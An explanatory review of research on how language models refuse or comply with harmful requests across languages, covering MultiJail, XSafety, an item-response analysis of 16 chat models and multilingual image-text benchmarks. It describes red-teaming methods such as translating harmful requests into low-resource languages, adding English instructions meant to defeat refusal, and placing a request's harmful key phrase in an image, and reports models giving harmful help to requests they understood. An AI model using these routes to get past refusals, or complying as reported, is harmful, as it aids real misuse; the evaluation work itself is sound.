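# Do language models refuse the harmful requests they understand? Comprehension and refusal across languages

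## Understanding a harmful request and refusing it are two different things

Developers train large language models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as violence, fraud or weapons. A model with this training usually refuses such a request, meaning that it declines or offers a safe alternative because the task is harmful. Much of this training is in English, but people use the models in many other languages, and a model that refuses a request in English may respond differently to the same request in Hausa or Igbo.

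When a language model receives a harmful request, it sometimes gives the harmful help and sometimes gives a harmless answer. A harmless answer is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised the harm and refused, or it may have failed to understand the request and produced something irrelevant. A model can also understand a harmful request and still help with it. The question is how often each of these happens in each language, and how to find out.

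The relevant experiments use non-adversarial requests, which are harmful requests written plainly, as text or as legible writing in an image, with no search for wording or pixels that defeat refusal. For models that take both images and text, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) separates these requests from images whose pixels an algorithm adjusts until the model fails. Such optimised images show what a determined attacker can achieve. Differences between languages are easier to interpret with plain requests, because these show what the model does when someone simply asks, without the effects of an attack.

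### Four outcomes

A model may or may not understand a harmful request, and it may or may not refuse it, which gives four possible outcomes. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) names all four in a study of egocentric assistants, software that runs in smart glasses, sees through the wearer's camera and answers spoken questions. The study does not compare languages, but its method can be applied directly to that comparison.

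Han and colleagues built 2,902 test items, each pairing a first-person video clip of three to ten seconds with a harmful request, as speech and as text. Language models wrote most of the requests and people wrote 393. Fifteen annotators checked and revised the generated ones. The researchers gave each request to the model and had a judge model (a language model that labels other models' answers) decide whether the answer was a safe refusal. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model what the user wanted to do, whether it could plausibly cause harm, and if so to whom, how and with what result. This prompt did not ask whether the model would help.

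The judge compared each description with a reference answer. A request counted as understood if the model named the intended action correctly and scored at least three of five points on the harm. One point was for the affected person, two were for how the harm comes about, and two were for its consequence. The threshold of three gave the best match with human annotators, with a balanced accuracy of 0.894 on 225 sampled answers.

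A model that understands and refuses is an *ideal guard*. One that understands and answers anyway shows an *alignment gap*. *Reflexive refusal* is refusing without understanding, and a *comprehension gap* is neither understanding nor refusing. Four of the nine models that went through both measurements show how differently the requests can fall, in per cent:

| Model | Ideal guard | Reflexive refusal | Alignment gap | Comprehension gap |
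|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 (open) | 4.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (open) | 13.9 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview (closed) | 35.1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 22.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (closed) | 72.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 |

The seven open models, those with downloadable weights, understood between 13.7% and 51.1% of the requests, and the two closed models understood 70.7% and 82.8%. VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused at similar rates, 26% and 23%, but VITA hadn't understood most of the requests it refused, while Qwen had. Gemini understood far more than either and still answered half of what it understood. Across all nine models, the models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest, so understanding a request roughly doubles the chance of a refusal but is far from ensuring one.

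Two features of the scoring matter when comparing languages. Answers count as "not refused" even if they fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when the model could not make out the scene, so the comprehension gap includes both harmful and useless answers. The test of understanding is also demanding. A model might detect that something is wrong with a request but be unable to spell out the consequence, and its refusal would then count as reflexive even though it had some basis.

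### What the unsafe rate leaves out

Most safety studies report a single number, the unsafe rate: the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge labels harmful. Suppose for a moment that a request the model misunderstands never leads to harm. Then

unsafe rate = share understood × share complied with when understood.

A model that understands 99% of harmful requests in English and complies with 15% of those would have an unsafe rate of 0.99 × 0.15, or about 15%. A model that understands 30% of the requests in a language it reads badly and complies with half of those would also have an unsafe rate of 15% (0.30 × 0.50).

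The English model understands the language well enough but needs to refuse more of the harmful requests it understands. The other model needs better comprehension, but improving comprehension alone would make it more dangerous. If its comprehension rose to 99% and it still complied with half of the harmful requests it understood, its unsafe rate would rise from 15% to just under 50%. Malik and colleagues use the term "safety-by-failure" for an unsafe rate that is low because the model understands so few requests.

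A model can misunderstand a request and still give a harmful answer. Han and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-Omni gave a harmful answer about covertly recording someone while failing every question about what was harmful in the request. Accounting for such cases means adding a term for the share of requests not understood multiplied by the share of those that still draw a harmful answer. The published number then depends on three unknown quantities.

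*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, a leading model at the time, on translated harmful requests and split the unsafe rate into two factors. The *following rate* is the share of answers that are relevant to the request, and the *harmful rate* is the share of relevant answers that are harmful. Multiplying them gives the unsafe rate. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, GPT-4 followed 65% of requests and 28% of the relevant answers were harmful. In Halh Mongolian the figures were 72% and 25%, so the unsafe rate was about 18% in both languages. In Chinese, GPT-4 followed every request and produced nothing harmful. The split is useful, but comprehension needs a separate test because both factors come from the same answer, and a model that understood a request but answered off topic would count as not having followed it.

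A low unsafe rate can mislead, because a model that doesn't comply with a harmful request hasn't necessarily refused it. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, with Somali wording that Dahir, a native speaker, had verified. One of the models, Aya-23-8B, complied with 17 requests in English and only 4 in Somali, so the unsafe rate alone makes Somali look much safer. But refusals also fell, from 83 to 5. The other 91 Somali answers were unclear, meaning incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. Four of the nine clear Somali answers were compliances, a higher proportion than in English, though nine answers are too few to estimate a rate.

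Dahir also ran a control with 50 harmless Somali prompts. Aya gave a helpful answer to 2% of them and refused 34%. Its trouble with Somali therefore has little to do with whether a request is harmful, and some of its few refusals of harmful requests may not have been caused by the harm either. The control can't show whether Aya fails at reading Somali or at writing it, because a model could fully understand a request and still be unable to write a Somali sentence in reply.

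### Why languages differ

A language model learns in two stages, and English dominates both. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives it most of what it knows of any language. Developers then train it further on examples of good and bad answers, which teaches it to refuse.

On pretraining, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews evidence that resources differ greatly across the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that multilingual models learn from far more English than any other language. On refusal training, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examines the technical reports of 24 top-ranking models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in several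 languages. Safety research also favours English. Among the conference papers on language-model safety that the study surveyed, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

Safety learned mainly from English does not transfer reliably to other languages, according to the literature summary in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). Refusal might still carry over if a model has learned to connect the languages well enough. Shen and colleagues translated safety examples into high- and low-resource languages and trained the open model Llama 2 on the mixture. The rate of harmful responses fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. They concluded that the bottleneck lies in pretraining, because a model learns little from safety examples in a language it barely knows. That is plausible, but the examples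 were machine-translated, and poor translations could also explain the smaller drop in the low-resource languages.

English could therefore have an advantage over other languages for two reasons. A model may not understand a harmful request in a language with too little pretraining text, or it may understand the request but not refuse it because there was too little refusal training in that language. The two shortages may not be equally severe in a given language.

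### Resource levels, translations and judges

Researchers usually sort languages into high-, medium- and low-resource groups by how much text is publicly available for training. The number of speakers has little effect on the grouping. Somali, for example, has 15 to 20 million speakers and counts as low-resource. Each study sets its own boundaries, and the groups are coarse. Within Shen and colleagues' low-resource group, GPT-4 followed 82% of requests in Armenian and 65% in Kamba, a difference that a group average doesn't show. A resource label also describes how much text is publicly available, not what a particular developer used. Aya-23 was deliberately made multilingual, but Somali is not among its 23 languages.

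The test requests are mostly translations from English. If a translation loses the harmful meaning, the model has nothing harmful to refuse, and its harmless answer is counted as safe behaviour. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) gives bad translation as the likely reason for low rates of unsafe answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu. To guard against this, Malik and colleagues have several models translate each request. Two of those models then translate the results back into English so that an automatic check can compare the meaning, and proficient speakers review the best candidates.

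In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that literal translation was not enough for a joint test that institutes from several governments ran in ten languages. English names left in the text turned some requests into mixtures of two languages. Some of the Cantonese requests stopped being a valid test of misuse because the annotators judged the answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and so applied Canadian law.

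In most studies, a judge model then labels the answers. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Japanese and Mandarin are widely used languages, so scarce text is not the only problem. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often labeled acceptable. These errors lower the measured unsafe rate.

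In low-resource languages the judge may also misread the answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares the harm labels that answers received before and after translation. The labels agreed for 72.4% of 163 answers to Igbo requests, compared with 94.7% for Haitian Creole. In the Igbo set, 31 labels changed from safe to harmful after translation and 14 changed from harmful to safe, which raised the harmful share from 46.6% to 57.1%. The comparison does not show which labels were right, but a ten-point difference is as large as many of the gaps between languages that such studies report.

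A refusal rate is somewhat more reliable than an unsafe rate. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, checked 185 answers by hand and found that both of their judge models matched people more closely on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it gave unsafe help. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges agree fairly well on explicit refusal and poorly on less visible qualities. Human checks would help most where they are hardest to arrange. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers, finds that most rely on a single judge model and that human validation is often inadequate.

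### Looking inside the model

With an open model, researchers can examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, as well as the answer itself. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Researchers can treat an activation as a point on a map with thousands of axes instead of two.

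To look for a direction that represents harmfulness, researchers can feed a model many harmful and harmless requests and record the activation at the same layer and position in each. If the two groups form separate clusters, the direction runs from the center of the harmless cluster to the center of the harmful one. A new request's harmfulness score is how far its activation lies along that direction. Calling this the direction for harmfulness implies that the score rises with the harm in a request, not with something that accompanies it. If the harmful examples were longer or full of alarming words, the score might rise with length or vocabulary instead. The claim therefore needs testing on new requests, ideally harmful and harmless ones in nearly the same words.

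This measure is useful for comparing languages. If a harmful request in Igbo scores high along a direction computed from English examples, the model has probably detected the harm, regardless of what it writes in response. A low score is more ambiguous, since the model may have missed the harm or may represent it differently in Igbo.

Refusal may have its own signal. Zhao and others (2025), cited by Han and colleagues, found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. *Minionese* (2026) measures both signals in each language. Confusingly, some papers use "refusal direction" to mean the direction from harmless to harmful requests.

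## Translated requests to commercial chat models, 2023 and 2026

Outside researchers usually reach commercial chat models through the company's service, which returns answers but not activations. They can send the same harmful request in many languages and compare the answers. Two groups did this on a large scale in 2023. A third group reused their requests on newer models in 2026 and found that English was the most unsafe language for about a third of the model versions it tested.

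### The first large comparisons

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a main source of pretraining text. The high-resource languages, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, each made up more than 1% of the archive. Arabic, Korean and Thai fell between 0.1% and 1%, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell below 0.1%.

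The tests had two settings. In the one the researchers called "unintentional", they sent each translated request as it stood, just as a speaker of the language might type it. In the "intentional" setting they added an English instruction written to defeat refusal. Only the unintentional setting uses non-adversarial requests, and the results below come from it. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and the figures are percentages of all answers:

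| Language | ChatGPT unsafe | ChatGPT invalid | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| High-resource average | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Medium-resource average | 11.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Low-resource average | 14.9 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Bengali | 28.3 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| Javanese | 8.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.3 |

The average unsafe rate in low-resource languages was 3.4 times that in high-resource languages for ChatGPT and 2.8 times for GPT-4, which Deng and colleagues summarized as about three times the likelihood of harmful content. Much of ChatGPT's gap comes from Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average would be 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Swahili was 7.9%, the same as in Vietnamese and less than half the 18.1% in Thai. GPT-4's results follow the resource ranking more closely, though each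 group has only three languages.

Different requests also drew unsafe answers in different languages. GPT-4's unsafe rate was at most 12.7% in any single language, but 27.3% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one language. A single rate per language can't show which requests draw unsafe answers in which languages.

The "invalid" columns help distinguish refusal from misunderstanding. GPT-4, acting as the judge, read the answers in English translation and labeled each one safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning irrelevant to the request or not a natural sentence. Deng and colleagues then divided the unsafe answers by all answers, so every invalid answer lowered the unsafe rate. This lowered GPT-4's own unsafe rates only slightly. They were 12.7% in Bengali and 11.4% in Javanese, and both become 13.2% if only valid answers count.

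Invalid answers make a very large difference to the results for the weaker open models. Vicuna, a model without specific safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57.1% of the English requests and 23.5% of the Bengali ones. The lower rate doesn't show that it was safer in Bengali, because 74.6% of its Bengali answers were invalid and 93% of the valid ones were unsafe. This was an early example of what Malik and colleagues later called safety-by-failure. The chat version of Llama 2 averaged only 1.7% unsafe answers in the low-resource languages, with 33.1% invalid. Deng and colleagues wrote that they could not easily tell whether its low rate came from safe answers or from more invalid ones.

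Even with three labels, "safe" covered both refusals and answers that contained nothing harmful. A model that misread a request and gave a fluent, harmless answer roughly on the subject would have counted as safe.

The other comparison of 2023, XSafety, had no label for invalid answers. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,800 test items in each of ten widely spoken languages, taking most of the items from a Chinese safety test. They translated the items with Google Translate, and professional translators proofread the results twice. The items are more mixed than MultiJail's. Six of the 14 categories are attacks on the model's instructions, and another consists of multiple-choice questions about physical safety. ChatGPT labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, except for answers to the multiple-choice questions.

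Wang and colleagues chose languages in which they thought the models could hold a conversation, and they reported that ChatGPT gave coherent answers even in Hindi and Bengali, but this may not have been true of every model they tested. Vicuna's unsafe rate on XSafety was 6.0% in English and 81.6% in Bengali. On MultiJail, where the judge could label an answer invalid, Vicuna's unsafe rate was lower in Bengali than in English. The comparison is loose because the two sets of requests differ, but one likely explanation is that XSafety's yes-or-no judge marked many of Vicuna's incoherent answers as unsafe. If so, Vicuna's failure to understand Bengali raised its unsafe rate on XSafety and lowered it on MultiJail.

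ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the XSafety items in English and an average of 15.9% in the other languages, including 37.4% in Bengali and 21.0% in Japanese. Part of this gap came from the automatic judge. When two people labeled a sample of ChatGPT's answers, they rated 9.3% unsafe in Hindi, compared with the judge's 13.6%, and 2.3% unsafe in English, compared with the judge's 2.0%. The gap between Hindi and English was still substantial by their labels, at 7.0 points rather than 11.6.

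### Giving each cause its own term

Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University reused the MultiJail requests in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) and collected far more data. They tested 16 chat models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most of the models ran at four settings for how randomly they choose words, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each of the 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million answers.

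GPT-5.2 graded every answer on a scale from 1 (directly usable help with the harm) to 5 (a clear refusal). Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe and scores from 1 to 3 as unsafe. Irrelevant, incoherent or missing answers scored 0, and the researchers left them out of the statistical analysis. Only 0.7% of all answers scored 0, whereas 13.3% of GPT-4's Javanese answers were invalid in 2023. Either the newer models handle these languages much better, or the newer judge marks fewer odd answers as invalid.

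The analysis borrows from educational testing. A pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty, and *item response theory* estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the pupil is a chat model and the right answer is a safe one. Zhang and colleagues model the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

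The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, about 95% at 3 and about 5% at −3. The terms inside are:

- θ, the model's robustness: how reliably it answers harmful requests safely in English.
- δ, the change in that model's robustness when it moves from English to another language.
- β, the hardness of the request: how difficult it is to answer safely in English.
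- γ, the difficulty of the language: how much harder requests in it are for all the models.
- τ, the prompt-specific gap: the extra difficulty of this request in this language, after the other terms have taken their share.
- α, the discrimination of the request: how sharply it separates robust models from weak ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so every other language is measured against it.

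One of the largest gaps in the study belongs to a request for help with stealing a car. Its τ was 8.2 in Bengali and 2.4 in Chinese, and the models answered it safely 42.9% of the time in Bengali and 88.0% in Chinese. To see how the formula yields such rates, take a model with a robustness of 0.9, roughly the average in the study. Suppose that the request has a hardness of −6.6, which makes it very easy to refuse in English, and a discrimination of 0.4, and leave δ and γ at zero. (These supposed values are illustrative and come close to the observed rates.) Then

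- English: 0.4 × (0.9 + 6.6) = 3.0, so 95% of answers are safe.
- Chinese: 0.4 × (0.9 + 6.6 − 2.4) = 2.0, so 88% are safe.
- Bengali: 0.4 × (0.9 + 6.6 − 8.2) = −0.3, so 43% are safe.

The model and the underlying request are the same in all three lines. The whole drop comes from τ, which measures the size of the problem but does not identify its cause.

A native speaker traced the result for this request to its Bengali translation, which asks how to warm up a car without setting off the alarm. The translator had taken an idiom literally. The models may have guessed the intended meaning from the mention of an alarm and helped, or they may have answered an innocent question and had the answer labeled unsafe. The safety rate alone doesn't show which happened. Other translations lost their harmful meaning in similar ways. For example, a request about selling drugs to children became, in Bengali,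 one about selling them medicine.

Such mistakes explain some of the extreme values but little of the overall variation. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved poor translations, compared with about two expected by chance. Across all the requests, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Some well-translated requests also had large gaps, and native speakers suggested a cultural reason for 12 of 30 of these. One request involved an American Social Security number, which means little to many Bengali speakers.

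Zhang and colleagues also observe that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 that involve theft average 4.0, the highest of any category. That average depends heavily on the car request, because at least eight of the 18 are that request in different languages. The other theft gaps average about 2, no higher than the figure for discrimination.

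The individual τ values are the least stable part of the model, since the data can't fully distinguish a language that is hard in general from one in which many requests happen to be hard. To separate γ from τ, the researchers assumed that most gaps are close to zero and used 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language as fixed points. When they used another language instead of English as the baseline, the ranking of the models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the list of the 100 largest gaps changed considerably.

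Overall, the model predicts well. Given one safe and one unsafe answer that were not in its training data, it gave the safe one the higher probability of being safe 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. When the researchers withheld all the data for one language, the figure was 87.5%. When they withheld a family of models, it was 83.4%, lower than the 86.3% they got by looking up how often the other families had answered the same request safely in the same language.

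A single robustness score per model also seems reasonable for these requests, because models that refused one kind of harm more often tended to refuse the others more often. The evidence for this was strong on MultiJail and borderline on XSafety.

### When English is the most unsafe language

The unsafe rates over all ten languages ran from 2.3% for the safest configuration to 28.1% for the least safe. The families differ both in how often they give unsafe answers and in where they do so:

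| Family | Configurations | Unsafe rate, % | Most unsafe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6 | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0 | 4 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 results would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave their highest share of unsafe answers in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek. Overall, the Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Most of these answers came from the versions that don't reason at length before answering, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions did so for 10.0% and 6.8%.

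The count of 22 overstates how broad the pattern is, because several configurations are the same model at a different level of randomness. Six of the 16 models did worst in English, and four of those six are versions of Grok. DeepSeek also did worst in English, although its unsafe rate was among the lowest in the study, so the reversal isn't limited to permissive models. But DeepSeek's rates were near 3%, and the differences between its languages are likely to be small.

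Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of XSafety, with one answer per item instead of ten. They again found 22 configurations that were most unsafe in English, this time out of 53 because errors forced them to drop eight Gemini configurations. The count matched by coincidence, since eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations showed the reversal. The repeat confirms that English can be the worst language for a sizable share of models, and that this doesn't depend on MultiJail's wording. It gives weaker support to the idea that the reversal is a fixed trait of particular model families. XSafety also contains many items that aren't plain harmful requests, and single answers are noisier than averages of ten.

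The researchers have no established explanation, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. Training a model to be very accommodating, mainly in English, might weaken refusal more in English than in other languages. Nobody has tested this on the models in question. MultiJail's requests might also work best in English because the collection began in English, but that should affect all the families alike.

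The results also come from one generation of models, mostly the smaller, cheaper ones in each family, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Did Grok understand what it refused?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok may have had a lower unsafe rate in Bengali than in English because it understood less Bengali. They had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, classify Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages as genuine responses or signs of incomprehension. GPT-4.1 mini classified 2.2% of all answers in the low-resource languages as signs of incomprehension. Removing the answers that showed incomprehension changed each language's unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, and the English rate remained 6 to 10 points higher than the others.

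The size of the gap allows a stronger test than this correction. Suppose that Grok understood every English request, that it was equally willing to help in every language once it understood, and that a misunderstood request never led to an unsafe answer. The last column shows how many requests it would then have to misunderstand for the lower rates to appear:

| Language | Unsafe rate, % | Marked as incomprehension, % | Misunderstanding needed, % |
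|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | – |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 30 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 33 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 44 |

For misunderstanding to explain the gap, the check would have to miss more than 60 cases of it for each one it caught in Bengali, and about six in Javanese. The argument is much stronger for Bengali because Javanese had more visible confusion and a smaller gap.

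However, the check could miss many cases of incomprehension. GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to mark as genuine every refusal of a harmful request, in any language, and every answer that engaged with the content at all. An answer counted as incomprehension only if it showed obvious signs of it, such as asking for a translation or having no connection with the request. A model that recognized one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest, which Han and colleagues would call a reflexive refusal, would be counted as having understood. The 2.2% is therefore best read as a minimum.

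The researchers also read 300 answers and requests from the configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. This makes it unlikely that Grok was mostly misreading the requests and answering a different question, but it doesn't show what prompted the refusals. Grok might have recognised the harm, reacted to a word, or been generally more cautious in languages it knows less well.

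A control with harmless requests, like Dahir's in Somali, would separate some of these explanations. If Grok readily answered harmless Bengali requests, that would rule out general caution. Testing comprehension separately, as later experiments with web-browsing agents did, would be more direct.

Even so, incomprehension is a poor explanation for most of Grok's gap. Grok would have to misread almost half of what people ask it in Bengali, yet it writes coherent Bengali and gives harmful help to one request in eight in that language. More plausibly, Grok understood many of the requests it refused in Bengali and would have helped with some of them in English. This evidence covers only Grok, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the check on the DeepSeek and Claude configurations that showed the same reversal.

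### Results from developers and governments

Developers test their models before release and publish the results in system cards. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Overall results like these can stay almost level while a model improves in English and gets worse in Swahili, so they don't show how it performs in each language.

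Governments have also produced such results. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the joint test in ten languages, and institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The test used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both of which have downloadable weights. In the published results they are labelled Model A and Model B, and which is which is not identified.

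Vij and colleagues report an *acceptability rate*, the share of answers that people judged both safe and relevant. Incoherent answers therefore lower a model's score, whereas they make a model look safer when the measure is the share of all answers that are unsafe, as in MultiJail. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for borderline cases during annotation, and the institutes recommended more detailed labels for gibberish and off-topic answers in future tests.

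On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Answers in other languages, including Mandarin, Japanese and Kiswahili, tended to be acceptable slightly less often than those in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. Some of this gap may reflect poor language ability more than a failure to refuse, since invented or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some categories. Each result comes from a single run. Over a third of the prompts were attempts to override the model's instructions, so the rates for separate categories are a better guide to how the models handle plain requests than the overall rates are.

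English did worse than other languages on privacy, meaning requests for people's private or sensitive information. Its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. The annotators often saw English answers that opened with a warning and then gave information that could help. The institutes tested Cantonese only on privacy and intellectual property. When only one of the English and Cantonese answers was acceptable, it was equally likely to be either one. These differences are small and come from two models, but they are based on human judgments of models outside the Stanford study, and they also go against the expectation that English is always the safest language.

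In the joint test, refusals also took different forms. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct no. In Cantonese they sometimes refused outright, sometimes advised the user against the plan, and sometimes moved the conversation to a legal alternative without mentioning the problem. A judge that looks for an explicit "I can't help with that" will undercount refusals in these languages, and someone reading only the refusal rate might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to recognize the harm.

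## The same request as text and as writing in an image: PALO, PARROT and Qwen3-VL

Some language models accept images as well as text, so a person can either type a harmful request or show the model a picture with the request written in it. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tried both in 12 languages on three open models, PALO, PARROT and Qwen3-VL. PALO and PARROT gave far fewer unsafe answers in some languages than in English, but they rarely refused in those languages. The researchers concluded that the two models hadn't understood the requests, which they called safety-by-failure. The sample answers make this conclusion convincing for many requests, but the researchers inferred comprehension from the answers and never tested it separately.

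In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model can process together with text, and the language model generates the answer. A typed request in Bengali mainly tests whether the language model understands Bengali, while the same request written in an image also tests whether the vision encoder can read the script. Comparing the two should help show which part caused a failure, though the parts turn out to be hard to separate.

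### An English benchmark in 12 languages

The requests began as the English test set *MM-SafetyBench*, for which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write questions on 13 scenarios that AI companies' usage policies restrict, such as fraud, hate speech and malware. They dropped duplicates and any question that GPT-4 was willing to answer precisely, which left 1,680. In each question, they identified the key phrase that made it harmful and moved that phrase into an image, as black letters on a white background. They then reworded the question to refer to the image, so the text no longer names what it asks for help with.

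Liu and colleagues call these images an attack because putting the request's words in an image is meant to get around refusal, but Malik and colleagues class them as non-adversarial because anyone can read the writing.

Even in English, moving the words makes a large difference. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model whose design PALO and PARROT follow, gave unsafe answers to the original benchmark. The figures are averages over scenarios, in per cent:

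| Scenarios | As text | As writing in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Eight on direct harm, such as fraud, malware and violence | 11 | 55 |
| Five on politics, government decisions, law, finance and health | 88 | 98 |
| All 13 | 41 | 72 |

The unsafe rate for direct harm rose almost fivefold. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is the training that connects the vision encoder to the language model, which usually contains no safety examples.

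The other five scenarios are harmful only in a special sense. An answer about politics counts as unsafe if it expresses an opinion, and an answer about law, money or health counts as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer and a warning. These scenarios supply 708 of the 1,680 questions, and the multilingual version keeps them. One of Malik and colleagues' examples of inconsistent safety is a question about chronic constipation. In English, the model declined to diagnose and recommended a doctor, while in Chinese it began asking about symptoms. Every average in the study combines differences like this one with differences in whether the model refuses to help with a crime.

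Malik and colleagues translated the benchmark's questions and key phrases into other languages and checked the translations by back-translation and human review. They also inspected the images by eye for broken or missing characters and, in Arabic and Urdu, for text running in the wrong direction. A badly drawn image would stop any model from reading the request, however good its vision encoder.

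Each question comes in three versions: text with a plain black image, writing in an image, and writing over a computer-generated picture. Across 12 languages, this makes 60,480 test items. When the writing was in the image, the researchers also varied its language independently of the prompt's, so an Arabic prompt could refer to English writing.

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, then judged whether each answer was a refusal or unsafe. Malik and colleagues instructed it to mark answers as safe if they did not refuse but collapsed into repetition or gibberish. Incoherent answers therefore lower the unsafe rate, as they did in MultiJail, but here no separate label shows how many there were.

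The refusal rate partly makes up for this. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to account for models whose answers were harmless only because they were nonsensical. IDEFICS, one of the 12 models they tested, had a low unsafe rate because its answers were irrelevant. Other models misread the image or described it instead of answering the question. Those tests were all in English, and Malik and colleagues extended the search for this failure across languages, where it could easily be mistaken for better safety.

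### How the three models learned their languages

PALO and PARROT added most of their languages late in training. *PALO* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2024) started from Vicuna, a chat version of the language model Llama 2. It trained Vicuna on 665,000 English examples, mostly conversations about images, and on about 150,000 conversations in each of nine other languages, which GPT-3.5 had translated from English. Vicuna had little knowledge of some of these languages, because English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining text and the share of Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu was negligible.

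PARROT supports six languages and builds on Qwen1.5, which had stronger pretraining in English and Chinese. In *Parrot*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to fix what they call multilingual erosion. After training on mostly English image data, models such as LLaVA tend to answer in English even when the user writes in another language. The researchers added small networks that adjust the image's representation to the language of the prompt, which required only about 10,000 examples per language.

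Both models use a CLIP vision encoder, which learned from images with largely English captions. Neither team trained the encoder further, so its ability to read text in images did not improve.

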